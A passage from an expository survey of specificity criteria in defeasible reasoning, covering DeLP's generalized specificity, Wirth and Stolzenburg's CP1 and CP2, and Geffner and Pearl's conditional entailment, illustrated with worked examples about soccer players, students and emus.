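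Later in 1992, Loui, Norman and colleagues published *Computing Specificity*, a technical report from Washington University in St. Louis on their attempt to implement a version of Poole's rule. To make the program reasonably efficient, they had to correct and improve one of Simari and Loui's 1992 lemmas, which they called a pruning lemma, and to do that they had to revise Poole's concept of specificity. They considered the resulting system a good candidate for multiple inheritance problems, in which an individual belongs to several kinds with different typical properties. They also found it useful for planning, although the search for possible plans remained a bottleneck.

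## How does defeasible logic programming compute generalized specificity?

Defeasible logic programming, or DeLP, is a programming language for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. A DeLP program contains facts, strict rules and defaults. When a user asks whether a statement holds, the interpreter looks for arguments for and against it, compares those that conflict, and accepts the statement if an argument for it survives. Alejandro García and Guillermo Simari built the language on Simari and Loui's theory of defeat and described it in *Defeasible Logic Programming*. In one early application, software agents used it to decide whether to buy or sell stocks.

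Stolzenburg and colleagues worked out how to compute generalized specificity, the criterion DeLP uses to compare arguments. They originally wanted to program agents for RoboCup, a robot soccer competition where a player has to act on contradictory knowledge.

### The definition and a soccer program

A literal is a simple statement, such as "Diego is a player", or its negation. Each DeLP rule is used to infer one literal from one or more others, and only from conditions to conclusion. The facts and strict rules must be consistent with one another, but the defaults may lead to contradictory conclusions.

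Generalized specificity is Simari and Loui's comparison carried over to DeLP. With D1, D2, g1, g2 and Fn as before, let F be the set of all literals that follow from the whole program, including those that follow only by defaults. The first argument is more specific than the second if this holds for every subset H of F:

If Fn ∪ H ∪ D1 ⊢ g1 and Fn ∪ H ⊬ g1, then Fn ∪ H ∪ D2 ⊢ g2.

The definition requires that every set that non-trivially activates the first argument also activates the second. It allows rules with several conditions and programs that mix strict rules with defaults, while several other approaches exclude one or both.

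The soccer program concerns Diego, who is an eager libero (a defender with no fixed opponent to mark), and Oli, who is a goalie. Its rules are:

- Liberos are players, and so are goalies (strict).
- Goalies do not kick (strict).
- Players normally kick.
- Liberos normally do not kick.
- Eager liberos normally kick.

There are three arguments about whether Diego kicks. The table lists the smallest sets of suppositions that activate each of them.

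| Argument | Conclusion | Activation sets |
|---|---|---|
| Player argument | Diego kicks | {player}, {libero} |
| Libero argument | Diego does not kick | {libero} |
| Eager argument | Diego kicks | {libero, eager} |

Supposing that Diego is a libero activates both the libero argument and the player argument, but supposing only that he is a player activates just the latter. The libero argument is therefore strictly more specific than the player argument. The eager argument is strictly more specific than the libero argument, because its activation set includes "libero", while the libero argument can be activated without activating the eager one.

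Stolzenburg and colleagues describe the eager argument as more precise than the libero argument because it uses more information. They describe the libero argument as more concise than the player argument because it goes directly from "libero" to its conclusion, without using the rule that liberos are players.

The argument with the longer path can be the more specific one, as in the network about ratites, so "more concise" in DeLP does not mean having fewer rules.

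The eager argument is also strictly more specific than the player argument, although both conclude that Diego kicks. Like Poole's criterion, the definition can rank arguments that do not conflict. This causes no problem in DeLP, which compares arguments only when their conclusions conflict. Oli's case needs no comparison, because the strict rule about goalies proves that he does not kick.

### Unfolding the conclusion

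A program that followed the definition literally would have to test every subset of F, which means 2^n subsets if F contains n literals. The soccer program yields nine literals, and so 512 subsets. The nine include "Oli kicks", which follows from the default about players even though no consistent argument supports it. If we complete the team with nine ordinary players, each adds two literals that have nothing to do with Diego, and the number of subsets rises to more than 134 million.

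Stolzenburg and colleagues avoid this by working backwards from the conclusion. They start with a completed argument, which consists of the argument's defaults and the strict rules needed for its derivation, but not the facts. The algorithm then goes as follows:

1. Start with a set that contains only the conclusion, and label it trivial.
2. For each literal in the set that is the conclusion of a rule in the completed argument, make a new set by replacing the literal with the rule's conditions.
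3. Label the new set trivial if the old set was trivial and the rule is strict. Otherwise label it non-trivial.
4. Do the same with each new set until no further sets appear, and keep the non-trivial ones.

This example applies the computation to one argument and is adapted from a program that the paper writes with letters instead of words. Diego slipped over and is limping. There are two strict rules: anyone who slips over has fallen, and an injured player is unavailable. There is also a default rule that a player who has fallen and is limping is normally injured. The argument's conclusion is that Diego is unavailable.

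| Set | Rule that produces it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| {unavailable} | none (starting point) | trivial |
| {injured} | injured players are unavailable (strict) | trivial |
| {fallen, limping} | players who have fallen and are limping are normally injured (default) | non-trivial |
| {slipped over, limping} | anyone who slips over has fallen (strict) | non-trivial |

The algorithm returns the last two sets. The labels enforce the non-triviality condition by excluding "Diego is injured", which proves that he is unavailable by a strict rule alone. To compare this argument with a rival, we only need to check whether each of the two sets also activates the rival, and then whether each of the rival's sets activates this argument. The literal method would require checking 32 sets.

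This removes irrelevant literals, but a single argument can still have many activation sets. For example, if a default has ten conditions and each follows from another literal by a strict rule, each condition can either stay or be replaced by that literal, so unfolding the argument produces 1,024 sets.

### A rule that belongs to neither argument

Finding the strict rules that complete an argument is harder than it looks. Mia, for example, is the foreign-born student with a citizen parent. Neither argument about whether she can vote uses the default that people with a citizen parent are normally citizens, but that default still affects the comparison.

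This is because it provides another derivation of the conclusion that Mia can vote. We can draw this derivation as a tree with "Mia can vote" at the root. Below the root are "adult" and "citizen", the conditions of the strict rule that adult citizens can vote. "Student" is below "adult", and "has a citizen parent" is below "citizen".

Stolzenburg and colleagues prune such a tree to fit the argument under comparison, deleting everything below any literal that is the conclusion of a default from outside the argument. In Mia's case, this removes "has a citizen parent" and leaves "citizen" as an endpoint. Unfolding the pruned tree leads from {can vote} to {adult, citizen}, which is still trivial. The default about students then leads to {student, citizen}, which is nontrivial and keeps the argument that she can vote from being more specific.

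An exact method has to search derivations that neither argument uses, so pruning takes a lot of computation. Stolzenburg and colleagues proved that comparing activation sets agrees exactly with the definition of generalized specificity if one completes the arguments from pruned trees. They left the definition unchanged, whereas Loui and colleagues had revised Poole's concept to correct the 1992 pruning lemma.

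But they also offered a way of completing an argument that takes less computation, because it ignores every derivation that uses an outside default. The DeLP implementation of the time used this version. It gives the more intuitive answer about Mia, but the proof of equivalence does not cover it. Wirth and Stolzenburg later looked for other orderings, partly because such comparisons take a lot of computation.

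### Comparing paths

The other method compares derivation trees directly. Each leaf of a tree has a path, which is the set of literals from that leaf up to, but not including, the root. One tree is at least as specific as a second if every path in the second contains all the literals of some path in the first.

The player argument has the single path {player, libero}, and the libero argument has the single path {libero}. The libero argument is strictly more specific because {player, libero} contains {libero} and not vice versa. The eager argument has two paths, {libero} and {eager}. It is strictly more specific than the libero argument, whose only path contains the eager argument's path {libero}, while {eager} contains no path of the libero argument. An argument can therefore be more specific by having shorter paths, which makes it more concise, or by having additional paths, which makes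 it more precise.

Comparing paths works because an activation set must contain at least one literal from every path of a derivation. Otherwise, some condition would lack support. If every path of the player argument contains a path of the libero argument, then any set with a literal from each path of the libero argument also has one from each path of the player argument. In the example with ten conditions, this means comparing ten paths instead of 1,024 sets.

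The method is most efficient when every rule has a single condition and there are no general strict rules. Each argument then has one path, and comparing two arguments takes a single subset test. Such programs closely resemble the inheritance networks for which Touretzky and others designed their measures.

An argument may have several derivations, so the full criterion requires that for each pruned tree of the more specific argument, some pruned tree of the other argument passes the test. Stolzenburg and colleagues proved that if an argument is more specific under this criterion, it is also more specific under the definition. They proved the converse only for programs without general strict rules.

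A small program shows why the restriction is necessary. Its facts are a and c. Its defaults are that a and b normally imply x, c normally implies b, c and d normally imply not-x, and a normally implies d. A strict rule says that b and d imply not-x. The argument for x has the activation sets {a, b} and {a, c}. Both also activate the argument for not-x, but by different routes:

- From {a, c}, we get d by default and then not-x by the default about c and d.
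- From {a, b}, we get d by default and then not-x by the strict rule.

By the definition, then, the argument for x is more specific. The comparison of paths misses this because it requires a single derivation of not-x that fits all the cases, and neither derivation does. The opposite comparison fails under both methods, so the argument for x should be strictly preferred, but the comparison of paths does not give it that preference.

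### When a strict link becomes a fact

Replacing a strict rule with a fact changed the result in the program about properties p, q and s. A fixed ranking of the defaults would not have reflected this change. The soccer defaults about liberos and eager liberos have the same form, so we can see how the change happens by unfolding the eager-libero argument.

Suppose a strict rule makes every libero eager. Unfolding "Diego kicks" gives {libero, eager}. We can then use the strict rule to replace "eager" with "libero", leaving {libero}. This set activates both arguments, so they are equally specific. If we delete the strict rule and record Diego's eagerness as a fact, the unfolding stops at {libero, eager}. The libero argument's set, {libero}, no longer activates the eager argument, so the eager argument becomes strictly more specific.

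Replacing the strict link with the default that liberos are normally eager would not break the tie. The default would become part of the eager argument, and {libero} would still be enough to activate that argument.

### Defaults with no condition

A presumption is a default with no condition, such as "the opponents are tired", which one accepts unless there are reasons against it. Stolzenburg and colleagues exclude presumptions because an argument that rests only on them needs no suppositions, so the empty set activates it. Two such arguments are always equally specific, even if one uses a single presumption and the other uses that one and several more.

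*Defeasible Logic Programming* admits presumptions as an extension of the language and gives an example of the trouble they cause. In soccer terms, its three arguments are:

- Diego is a libero, so he does not kick.
- This is presumably a friendly match, so Diego kicks.
- Diego is a libero and the opponents are presumably tired, so he kicks.

The libero argument is strictly more specific than the argument from the friendly match, because the latter can be activated without supposing any facts. This seems right, since a fact should count for more than a presumption. But between the libero argument and the argument from tired opponents, neither is strictly more specific. Supposing that Diego is a libero activates both, because the argument from tired opponents supplies its own second condition.

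It is not obvious which of these two arguments should win. García and Simari object to the tie because the argument from tired opponents uses more information. They also suggest that arguments based on facts should beat those based on presumptions, which would favor the other argument. A later criterion, presumption-enabled specificity, treats presumptions as a weakness. It prefers an argument that uses only a subset of another's presumptions (Furman, Malvicini and colleagues, 2023, *A Neuro-symbolic Approach to Argument Comparison in Structured Argumentation*).

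### From comparison to an answer

The interpreter compares a counterargument with the part of the argument it attacks. If the counterargument is strictly more specific, it is a proper defeater. If neither is strictly more specific, the counterargument is a blocking defeater. If it is strictly less specific, it is not a defeater. Simari and Loui had no blocking defeaters and dealt with ties separately.

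DeLP also replaces their levels with a dialectical tree. The root is an argument for the statement in question, and the children of each argument are its defeaters. Working from the bottom up, the interpreter marks an argument as undefeated if it has no defeaters in the tree or if all of them are defeated. DeLP accepts a statement as warranted if some argument for it is undefeated at the root of its own tree.

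If we ask whether Diego kicks, DeLP answers "yes" because the eager argument has no defeaters. If we ask whether he does not kick, the eager argument is a proper defeater of the libero argument, and DeLP answers "no" because it accepts the opposite. It answers "undecided" if it accepts neither a statement nor its negation, and "unknown" if the statement does not occur in the program's language.

The interpreter often needs only part of the tree, because one undefeated defeater is enough to defeat an argument. In one example from *Defeasible Logic Programming*, the tree contains seven arguments, three of which are defeaters of the root. One of these three has no defeaters, so the root is defeated regardless of the other branches.

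Without restrictions, a tree could grow forever, for example when two arguments defeat each other. García and Simari therefore require that each branch be finite and that no argument, or part of one, reappear later in the same branch. They also require the arguments on each side to be consistent with one another. Without this requirement, DeLP would accept both a statement and its negation in one of their examples.

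DeLP also restricts how ties are handled by allowing only a proper defeater to follow a blocking one. Suppose Hobbes is a tiger, a baby and a pet. Tigers are normally dangerous, while babies and pets are normally not. The tiger argument blocks the baby argument. Without the restriction, the pet argument could then block the tiger argument and restore the baby argument, which would amount to letting two arguments outvote one. DeLP instead leaves it undecided whether Hobbes is dangerous.

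This rule also affects which conclusions DeLP draws when a conflict is unresolved. Suppose that Dick, who is both a Quaker and a Republican, lives in Chicago. People in Chicago normally have a gun, but pacifists in Chicago normally do not. The argument that Dick has no gun is strictly more specific, so it properly defeats the argument that he has one. But it relies on his being a pacifist, and the argument from his Republicanism is a blocking defeater for that claim. The Quaker argument cannot be used in reply, because it would be a second blocking defeater in a row. DeLP therefore concludes that Dick has a gun, while leaving open whether he is a pacifist.

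Simari and Loui's levels give a different result because a tie never stops an argument from interfering with others. The argument that Dick has no gun therefore prevents the opposite conclusion from being accepted, and the question remains open. García and Simari consider this spread of indecision a problem. However, the only reason to doubt that Dick has a gun is that he may be a pacifist, and DeLP itself does not settle whether he is. A cautious reasoner might well prefer to leave both questions open.

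Both theories use the same comparison here and differ only in how they evaluate the conflicts. García, Prakken and Simari (2019) examined such differences between DeLP and ASPIC+, a general framework for argumentation with strict and defeasible rules. They proved for three definitions of attack that, with a suitable choice of semantics, the two systems' notions of an accepted conclusion are equivalent.

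Some of DeLP's unwelcome results also arise during evaluation. For example, DeLP, like Simari and Loui's theory, accepts that Dana, the senior public defender, earns over $100,000. Alessio (2016), in *Argumentos Máximamente Específicos en Argumentación Rebatible*, attributed counterintuitive results in DeLP to a common cause and proposed selecting the maximally specific arguments before the analysis begins.

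### Replacing the criterion

The interpreter can build the dialectical tree using any test that determines which of two arguments is better, so the user can replace specificity with another test. García and Simari, for example, define one based on priorities between defaults. Under this test, argument A is better than argument B if at least one default in A ranks above a default in B, and no default in B ranks above one in A.

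García and Simari apply priorities between defaults to a decision about a stock. The price is good, which is normally a reason to buy. But the company is involved in a merger, which normally makes a company risky, and risk is normally a reason not to buy. Neither argument is more specific, since a good price and a merger are separate pieces of information. If the programmer ranks the default about risk above the default about price, the argument against buying wins. García and Simari also suggest comparing arguments by specificity first and using priorities only when neither argument is more specific.

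Generalized specificity was still DeLP's default criterion in 2023, according to Furman and colleagues, but they argued that practical applications may need criteria suited to their subject. They described a recommender system built on DeLP that can switch or combine criteria. They also proposed training a neural network on pairs of arguments labelled with the winner, so that nobody would have to write the criterion down. In tests on artificial programs with generalized specificity and presumption-enabled specificity, they found that the network could learn a criterion under certain conditions.

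In their data, DeLP made an average of about 10 comparisons between arguments for each simple program without blocking defeaters, and about 244 for each complex program with them. The amount of computation each comparison takes therefore matters a good deal in practice.

More recent work continues to move toward preferences that come from outside the rules. In the Journal of Applied Logics (2025), Teze, Godo and Simari combine planning by defeasible argumentation with preferences, following earlier papers by members of the group on context-dependent preferences and hierarchies of values. ErgoAI, a related system, includes the choice of argumentation theory in the software. According to *Multi-paradigm Logic Programming in the ErgoAI System* (2026), it comes with about a dozen such theories, which can simulate or approximate a number of other approaches to defeasible reasoning.

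## Do extra intermediate claims make an argument less specific?

Extra intermediate claims can make an argument less specific under the criteria of Poole, Simari and Loui, and DeLP. In the case of Fred, the university student, the argument that he has a job loses because supposing only that he is an adult activates it but not its rival. Yet we only presumed that Fred is an adult, using one of the losing argument's own defaults.

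In *David Poole's Specificity Revised*, Wirth and Stolzenburg (2013) argued that such presumptions should not count. Their corrected relation, which they later named CP1, compares arguments using only suppositions that we can derive without defaults. It fixes two faults of the older criteria but makes Fred's case a tie.

### What an activation set may contain

We call a statement established if it follows from the facts and general rules alone. For example, "Edna is a bird" is established because all emus are birds, but "Fred is an adult" is not, because students are normally, but not necessarily, adults.

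Let E be the set of established statements. Generalized specificity, the version used in DeLP, draws its suppositions from the larger set F, which also includes literals that follow only by default. It requires, for every subset H of F:

If Fn ∪ H ∪ D1 ⊢ g1 and Fn ∪ H ⊬ g1, then Fn ∪ H ∪ D2 ⊢ g2.

Under CP1, the first argument is more specific than the second if at least one of these conditions holds:

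1. g1 ∈ E.
2. g2 ∉ E, and every subset H of E that activates the first argument also activates the second.

The main change is from F to E. It makes a separate non-triviality condition unnecessary, because if g1 follows from established statements by general rules alone, then g1 is established and the first condition applies. The first condition also applies to the example of a thirsty person who should have a drink by a general rule and a beer by a default. The argument for a drink now ranks strictly higher because its conclusion is established.

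CP1 also changes what it takes to activate an argument. Suppose a museum admits every adult with a ticket, and Fred has a ticket. Under generalized specificity, activating the argument that he can go in requires supposing both that he is a student and that he has a ticket. Under CP1, supposing that he is a student is enough, because the default about students then lets us conclude that he is an adult, and we may use any known fact in the strict steps that follow. Wirth and Stolzenburg reason that the defeasible part of an argument should not become more specific because of facts that enter only after that part is complete.

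These changes decide two cases that the older criteria left open. One is whether there will be cake when the guest hears somebody come in noisily. The arguments for and against cake tied under the older criteria because of the suppositions "it is grandma" and "it is grandpa". CP1 excludes both suppositions because neither is established, which leaves the noise and the arrival. The argument against cake depends on both, while the argument for cake depends only on the arrival, so the argument against cake wins, as it did in Loui's system.

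The other case is Mia, the foreign-born student with a citizen parent. The supposition that she is a student and a citizen prevented the better argument from being preferred, but her citizenship follows only from a default. Without that supposition, the argument that she can vote is strictly more specific. A program can also ignore the default about citizenship, because neither argument uses it, so it doesn't need the pruning that complicated the computation in DeLP.

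CP1 never reverses a preference given by generalized specificity if neither conclusion is established and no general rule has more than one condition. At most, it turns the preference into a tie.

### Winning twice and still not winning

Ana is driving when a warning light comes on. The engine is also noisy and smoking. Her rules are:

- If the light is on, she normally need not stop.
- If the light is on and the engine is noisy, the car normally needs a mechanic.
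- If the light is on and the engine is noisy and smoking, it is normally overheating.
- If the engine is overheating, she should normally stop.
- A car with an overheating engine needs a mechanic (a general rule).

The table shows the smallest activation sets of three arguments, leaving out those that the non-triviality condition excludes.

| Argument | Under generalized specificity | Under CP1 |
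|---|---|---|
| Ana should stop | {light, noise, smoke}, {overheating} | {light, noise, smoke} |
| The car needs a mechanic | {light, noise} | {light, noise} |
| Ana need not stop | {light} | {light} |

Under generalized specificity, the argument for stopping is strictly more specific than the argument for a mechanic. Both activation sets of the argument for stopping lead to the conclusion that the car needs a mechanic, one through the default about noise and the other through the general rule. The argument for a mechanic is strictly more specific than the argument for driving on, because a set containing both the light and the noise contains the light.

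In DeLP, the arguments for stopping and for driving on are incomparable in specificity, even though the first uses all three warning signs and the second uses one. The argument for stopping is not more specific because supposing only that the engine is overheating activates it and not its rival. DeLP leaves it undecided whether Ana should stop.

The relation is not transitive because the non-triviality condition depends on which argument is under comparison. "The engine is overheating" proves by a general rule that the car needs a mechanic, so it doesn't count when we compare the argument for a mechanic with the argument for driving on, but it does count when we compare the argument for stopping with the argument for driving on. The same example shows that the relation is also not transitive under Poole's original wording or under Simari and Loui's.

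I adapted this case from one by Wirth and Stolzenburg about someone who has to decide quickly whether to smile, kiss or propose. In their case, the intermediate claim is that the encounter is promising, and a general rule leads from that claim to a kiss. They suggest adding rules that make proposing incompatible with the other two actions. But the argument for proposing then contradicts itself, because its intermediate claim implies a kiss, so it would not count as an argument in DeLP. In Ana's case the only conflict is between stopping and driving on, so all three count as arguments in DeLP.

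CP1 ignores the supposition that the engine is overheating, and the argument for stopping wins. It is also transitive in general. Suppose that argument A is more specific than B under CP1, and B more specific than C:

1. If A's conclusion is established, A is more specific than C by the first condition.
2. If it is not, A must be more specific than B by the second condition, so B's conclusion is not established either.
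3. B must then also be more specific than C by the second condition, so C's conclusion is not established.
4. Every set of established statements that activates A also activates B, and every such set that activates B also activates C. Every one that activates A therefore activates C.

The last step fails for the older relations because a set that activates A may yield B's conclusion trivially, and the comparison between B and C does not cover such sets.

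One could instead keep the older relation and add every preference that a chain of comparisons implies. Wirth and Stolzenburg (2014) rejected this remedy in *David Poole’s Specificity Revised*, the conference version of their paper. It has no direct intuitive motivation, it keeps the older relation's other faults, and they saw no efficient way to compute it.

### Combining arguments

The other fault concerned the household of the students Fred and Gina. The supposition that Fred is a student and Gina is unemployed kept the no-earner argument from beating the two-earner argument. CP1 excludes this supposition because Gina's unemployment is not established. Only the supposition that both are students remains, and it activates both combined arguments, so they tie, as the separate arguments about Fred and Gina now do.

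Suppose instead that Fred studies medicine and Gina studies art. Medical students are all adults by a general rule, art students are only normally adults, and both are normally unemployed. CP1 then prefers the argument that Fred is unemployed and finds a tie for Gina, so the no-earner argument should win overall. It does win, because "Fred is an adult and Gina is an art student" now consists of established statements and activates only the argument for two earners. The older criteria still find the combined arguments incomparable.

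Wirth and Stolzenburg note that the repair can fail in a borderline case, when one part of the combined argument has an established conclusion and the other does not. Suppose that both are ordinary students again and we know that Fred is unemployed. The no-earner argument now requires only that Gina is a student, because we can add the fact of Fred's unemployment at the end. The two-earner argument still requires that both are students, so CP1 ranks it as strictly more specific, even though it contradicts a known fact.

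DeLP would discard the two-earner argument before any comparison, because it requires arguments to be consistent with the facts and general rules. Wirth and Stolzenburg dropped this requirement as superfluous, but CP1 seems to need it. The same problem arises with Mia if we make it a general rule that people with a citizen parent are citizens. The argument that she can vote then needs only the supposition that she is a student, because her citizenship is established and adult citizens can vote. The argument that she cannot vote also needs her foreign birth, so it is strictly more specific. But it relies on her being an adult, which together with her citizenship proves that she can vote. Wirth and Stolzenburg consider this result sound in an example with the same structure, because the winning argument needs more information. It is hard to see why needing more information should favor an argument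 that is inconsistent with the facts and general rules.

Outside the borderline case, they take it as obvious that combining better arguments gives a better argument. This can also fail, however, if the parts share an intermediate claim. Suppose the facts are a and b, and consider two pairs of arguments:

- One argument goes from a to p to x, and its rival goes directly from a to not-x.
- One argument goes from b to p to y, and its rival goes directly from b to not-y.

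All the steps are defaults. Each pair ties under CP1, because both sides need the same fact. But the combined argument for x and y contains both defaults that lead to p, so a alone activates it. The combined argument for not-x and not-y needs both facts and is therefore strictly more specific. So CP1 repairs Poole's example and many like it but does not guarantee the general property.

### Is Fred's case really a tie?

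The only established statement about Fred is that he is a student, and it activates both the argument that he is employed and the argument that he is not. Under CP1, the two arguments are therefore equally specific. Since the argument for unemployment no longer wins at this intermediate claim, the question of whether he has a mortgage also stays open.

According to Wirth and Stolzenburg, this change was the main obstacle to the acceptance of CP1. Some researchers had become so used to the traditional answer that they required any criterion to give it.

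Their defence starts from the reason for preferring the emu argument in Edna's case. Somebody who writes the strict rule "emus are birds" without adding that birds are emus presumably means that some birds are not emus. "Emu" is then the narrower description, so an argument that needs it is more specific. This reasoning fails if the link is a default. "Students are normally adults" does not place students inside the class of adults, and we cannot say exactly which students it is meant to cover. If we could, we could have written a strict rule for them. Nor can we infer anything from the missing converse, since the language cannot express that two descriptions normally coincide.

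Wirth and Stolzenburg also ask whether inserting an intermediate claim should make an argument less specific. If we replaced the two steps from student to adult to employed with a single default, that students are normally employed, the argument would start from the same fact and reach the same conclusion, but it would tie with its rival under every criterion. They conclude that a criterion should depend on the overall effect of the defaults, not on how finely their author divided them.

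I think this argument is weaker than it seems. Two defaults saying that students are normally employed and normally unemployed look like a mistake, whereas a default that adults are normally employed and one that students normally aren't look like a rule and its exception. The intermediate claim is therefore evidence of what the author meant, and CP1 discards it. If the two arguments tie, the default about students can't be used to conclude that an ordinary student like Fred is unemployed, although that is presumably why someone wrote it.

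Wirth and Stolzenburg reply that the traditional answer may be right for reasons other than specificity, such as a preference for shorter chains of defaults. Since CP1 ranks the arguments as equal rather than incomparable, one can add a tie-breaker in favor of the argument whose longest chain of defaults is shorter. This gives the traditional answer for Fred, but the comparison again involves counting steps, so the result depends on how finely the author divided the reasoning.

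They also call the example unstable. If we add a general rule that students are adults, CP1 and Poole's criterion both yield the conclusion that Fred is unemployed. If we instead add the fact that Fred is an adult, CP1 again ranks the argument for unemployment above the original two-default argument. But Poole's criterion ranks these two arguments the same way in all three versions. The instability therefore comes from CP1, which makes the comparison depend on which claims are established.

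The answer depends largely on what specificity should measure. If it measures how much of the known evidence an argument uses, Fred's case is a tie, because both arguments use the same single fact. If it should also detect exceptions, treating the case as a tie is a mistake.

### When precision and concision pull apart

We prefer the more precise argument and the more concise one. At most one of these preferences has mattered in each comparison so far, but they can also favour different arguments.

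Suppose that Edna lives in an enclosure whose roof is normally open in summer, and it is summer. By general rules, she escapes if she flies and the roof is open, and she does not escape if she does not fly. The defaults about birds and emus are unchanged. There are two arguments about her escape:

- Edna is an emu, so she does not fly, so she does not escape.
- Edna is a bird, so she flies. It is summer, so the roof is open. So she escapes.

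The first argument is more concise, since it starts from "emu" where the second needs only "bird". The second is more precise, since it also uses the season. They are incomparable under both CP1 and the older criteria, because "Edna is an emu" activates only the first and "Edna is a bird and it is summer" activates only the second. Wirth and Stolzenburg, whose example has the same form, regard the conflict between preferring conciseness and preferring precision as irresolvable.

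Neither complete argument about Edna is more specific, so a system that compares only whole arguments can't use specificity to choose between them. Simari and Loui's theory and DeLP also allow an attack on an intermediate claim. The argument that Edna does not fly defeats the intermediate claim that she does, and information about the season has no bearing on that claim. Edna therefore stays in the enclosure.

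### Computing the corrected relation

Restricting suppositions to established statements reduces the search. In the soccer program about Diego and Oli, six of the nine literals are established, leaving 64 subsets to test instead of 512. With nine ordinary players added, there are 32,768 instead of more than 134 million. But the number still doubles with each additional established statement.

The search is much easier if no general rule has a condition. Each argument without superfluous defaults then has exactly one smallest activation set, namely the facts that its defaults use. One defeasible argument is more specific than another if it uses every fact the other uses, so a single subset test is enough. In this case, CP1 amounts to Loui's preference for the argument that uses more of the evidence.

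Comparing paths saves a lot of work in DeLP, but the method does not carry over to CP1. Every path of the argument for cake contains "grandma" and every path of the argument against it contains "grandpa", so neither argument's paths contain the other's. Comparing paths therefore misses the preference that results from CP1.

Wirth and Stolzenburg designed a second relation, CP2, to make the search easier. It ignores defaults that derive something already established. For example, if we record the fact that Fred is an adult, we no longer need the default that students are adults. CP1 still counts both "Fred is a student" and "Fred is an adult" as activation sets of the two-default argument for employment. CP2 works backwards from the conclusion and stops at the first established statement on each branch, so it finds only "Fred is an adult". They call the result an immediate activation set.

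Under CP2, the first argument is more specific than the second if the first argument's conclusion is established. It is also more specific if the second argument's conclusion is not established and every immediate activation set of the first yields an immediate activation set of the second through the general rules. In the Edna example, the bird argument's only immediate activation set is {bird} and the emu argument's is {emu}, so the two would be incomparable without the general rule that emus are birds.

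When Fred's adulthood is recorded as a fact, the arguments about his job are incomparable under CP2, because no general rule connects "student" and "adult". This seems better than CP1's preference for unemployment, which depends on a default that the argument for employment no longer needs. CP2 is also transitive, and it gives the same result as CP1 on every example in the paper except one that Wirth and Stolzenburg constructed to separate them. Both criteria make the original case of Fred a tie.

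Neither relation has a known decision procedure for all sets of rules, nor do the older ones. One reason is that a few rules can generate infinitely many statements. If Edna is an emu, for instance, the rule "the mother of an emu is an emu" lets us infer that her mother is an emu, her mother's mother is an emu, and so on. A program can confirm that a statement is established by finding a derivation, but if none exists, it may search forever. CP2 may continue past a claim only if that claim is not established, so the program must also be able to confirm that no derivation exists.

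Variables cause a further difficulty. Suppose a program searching for animals that fly works backwards from "something flies" to "something is a bird" to "something is an emu", and only then finds Edna. It should have stopped at "Edna is a bird", which is established, but it had not yet identified the animal as Edna. Wirth and Stolzenburg's procedure prints "breach" in such cases to warn that it may have missed an activation set.

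For practical use, they suggest fixing a finite set of derivations in advance, such as those that a theorem prover finds within a time limit, and keeping only the instances of facts and rules that occur in them. Everything the comparison needs is then finite, so a program can decide CP2 by listing the immediate activation sets.

The worst-case running time is still exponential, on the order of mⁿ, where n is the number of different literals that appear as conclusions of the rules and m is the largest total number of conditions across all rules that share a conclusion. With m = 3 and n = 20, mⁿ is about 3.5 billion. Wirth and Stolzenburg's Prolog program handled all the examples in their paper without noticeable delay, but those examples are tiny. The time limit can also affect the answer, because if the prover runs out of time before deriving a claim, the claim drops out of the comparison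 and a different argument may win. One can be sure of avoiding this only when the rules have finitely many instances to begin with.

### Uses of the corrected relation

Wirth and Stolzenburg tried to apply specificity to question answering as part of *The RatioLog Project*. A system such as LogAnswer usually finds several candidate answers, each with its own derivation, which may use defaults. Asked who Pierre Fermat's mother was, it might find one derivation for Claire de Long and another for Françoise Cazeneuve. One idea was to choose the answer with the more specific argument, but this helps little if many pairs of arguments are incomparable. According to the project's report, one advantage of the corrected relation is that it can compare more arguments in practice than Poole's.

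Wirth and Stolzenburg also proposed using their orderings in ASPIC+, which leaves it to the user to decide how to compare arguments.

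## How does conditional entailment derive priorities from the whole set of defaults?

The criteria covered so far compare two arguments by what it takes to activate each, while conditional entailment ranks the defaults themselves. Its ranking follows from the requirement that every default in the set be usable when its condition is all we know, so nobody has to supply the ranking separately. Hector Geffner and Judea Pearl introduced the method in *Conditional entailment* (1992) to combine two readings of what a default means.

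### Two readings of a default

A default can be read, as in Reiter's default logic and Poole's theories, as permission to extend one's beliefs as long as they stay consistent. This reading handles irrelevant information well. We can still conclude that a red bird flies, since nothing connects colour with flight. But, as in Edna's case, this reading alone doesn't determine whether a penguin flies.

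On the other reading, a default describes what holds when its condition is all we know. In terms of probability, "birds normally fly" means that the probability of flying, given that something is a bird, is as close to 1 as we like. A conclusion follows if its probability must then also be close to 1. Penguins can be a tiny fraction of birds, so nearly all birds can fly even if nearly all penguins don't, and only the default about penguins determines what we conclude about whether a penguin flies. But red birds might also be a tiny and flightless fraction of birds, so we can't conclude that a red bird flies. Logicians call this cautious form of inference ε-entailment.

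Each reading fails where the other succeeds. According to Dung and Son, Geffner and Pearl wanted a single framework with the strengths of both. They applied defaults as licences, but under a priority order that makes every default true on the second reading.

### The definition

A world, in this setting, settles every statement as true or false. It breaks a default if the default's condition is true in it and the conclusion false. The definition then has five parts:

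1. A set of defaults tolerates the default "if p, normally q" if p and q are both true in some world that obeys the general rules and breaks nothing in the set.
2. A priority order ranks some defaults below others. No default ranks below itself, and if a ranks below b and b below c, then a ranks below c. Many pairs may stay unranked.
3. The order is admissible if, whenever a set of defaults does not tolerate some default d, at least one member of the set ranks below d.
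4. One world is preferable to another if they break different defaults and, for every default that only the first world breaks, only the second breaks some higher-ranking one.
5. A conclusion follows from the facts if, under every admissible order, it is true in every preferred world. A preferred world is one that fits the facts and the general rules and to which no other such world is preferable.

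The third part is the most important. If a set does not tolerate d, we cannot apply d and keep the whole set. We must give up a default in the set, and that default must be ranked below d.

The fifth part usually requires checking only a few of the many admissible orders. Adding rankings to an order can only make more worlds preferable to others, so a conclusion that holds under an admissible order also holds under every admissible order that extends it. We therefore only need to check the smallest admissible orders.

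### Tweety keeps his wings

Geffner and Pearl's penguin example makes the link between penguins and birds a default. With a default about wings added, there are four:

- Birds normally fly.
- Penguins normally do not fly.
- Penguins are normally birds.
- Birds normally have wings.

Suppose Tweety is a penguin and does not fly. If he is also a bird, as penguins normally are, he violates the default "birds fly". The set {birds fly, penguins are birds} therefore does not tolerate "penguins do not fly", so one of the two defaults in the set must rank below it.

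Suppose that Tweety is a penguin and a bird. "Birds fly" and "penguins do not fly" cannot both apply to Tweety, so the set containing these two defaults does not tolerate "penguins are birds". At least one of the two must therefore rank below "penguins are birds".

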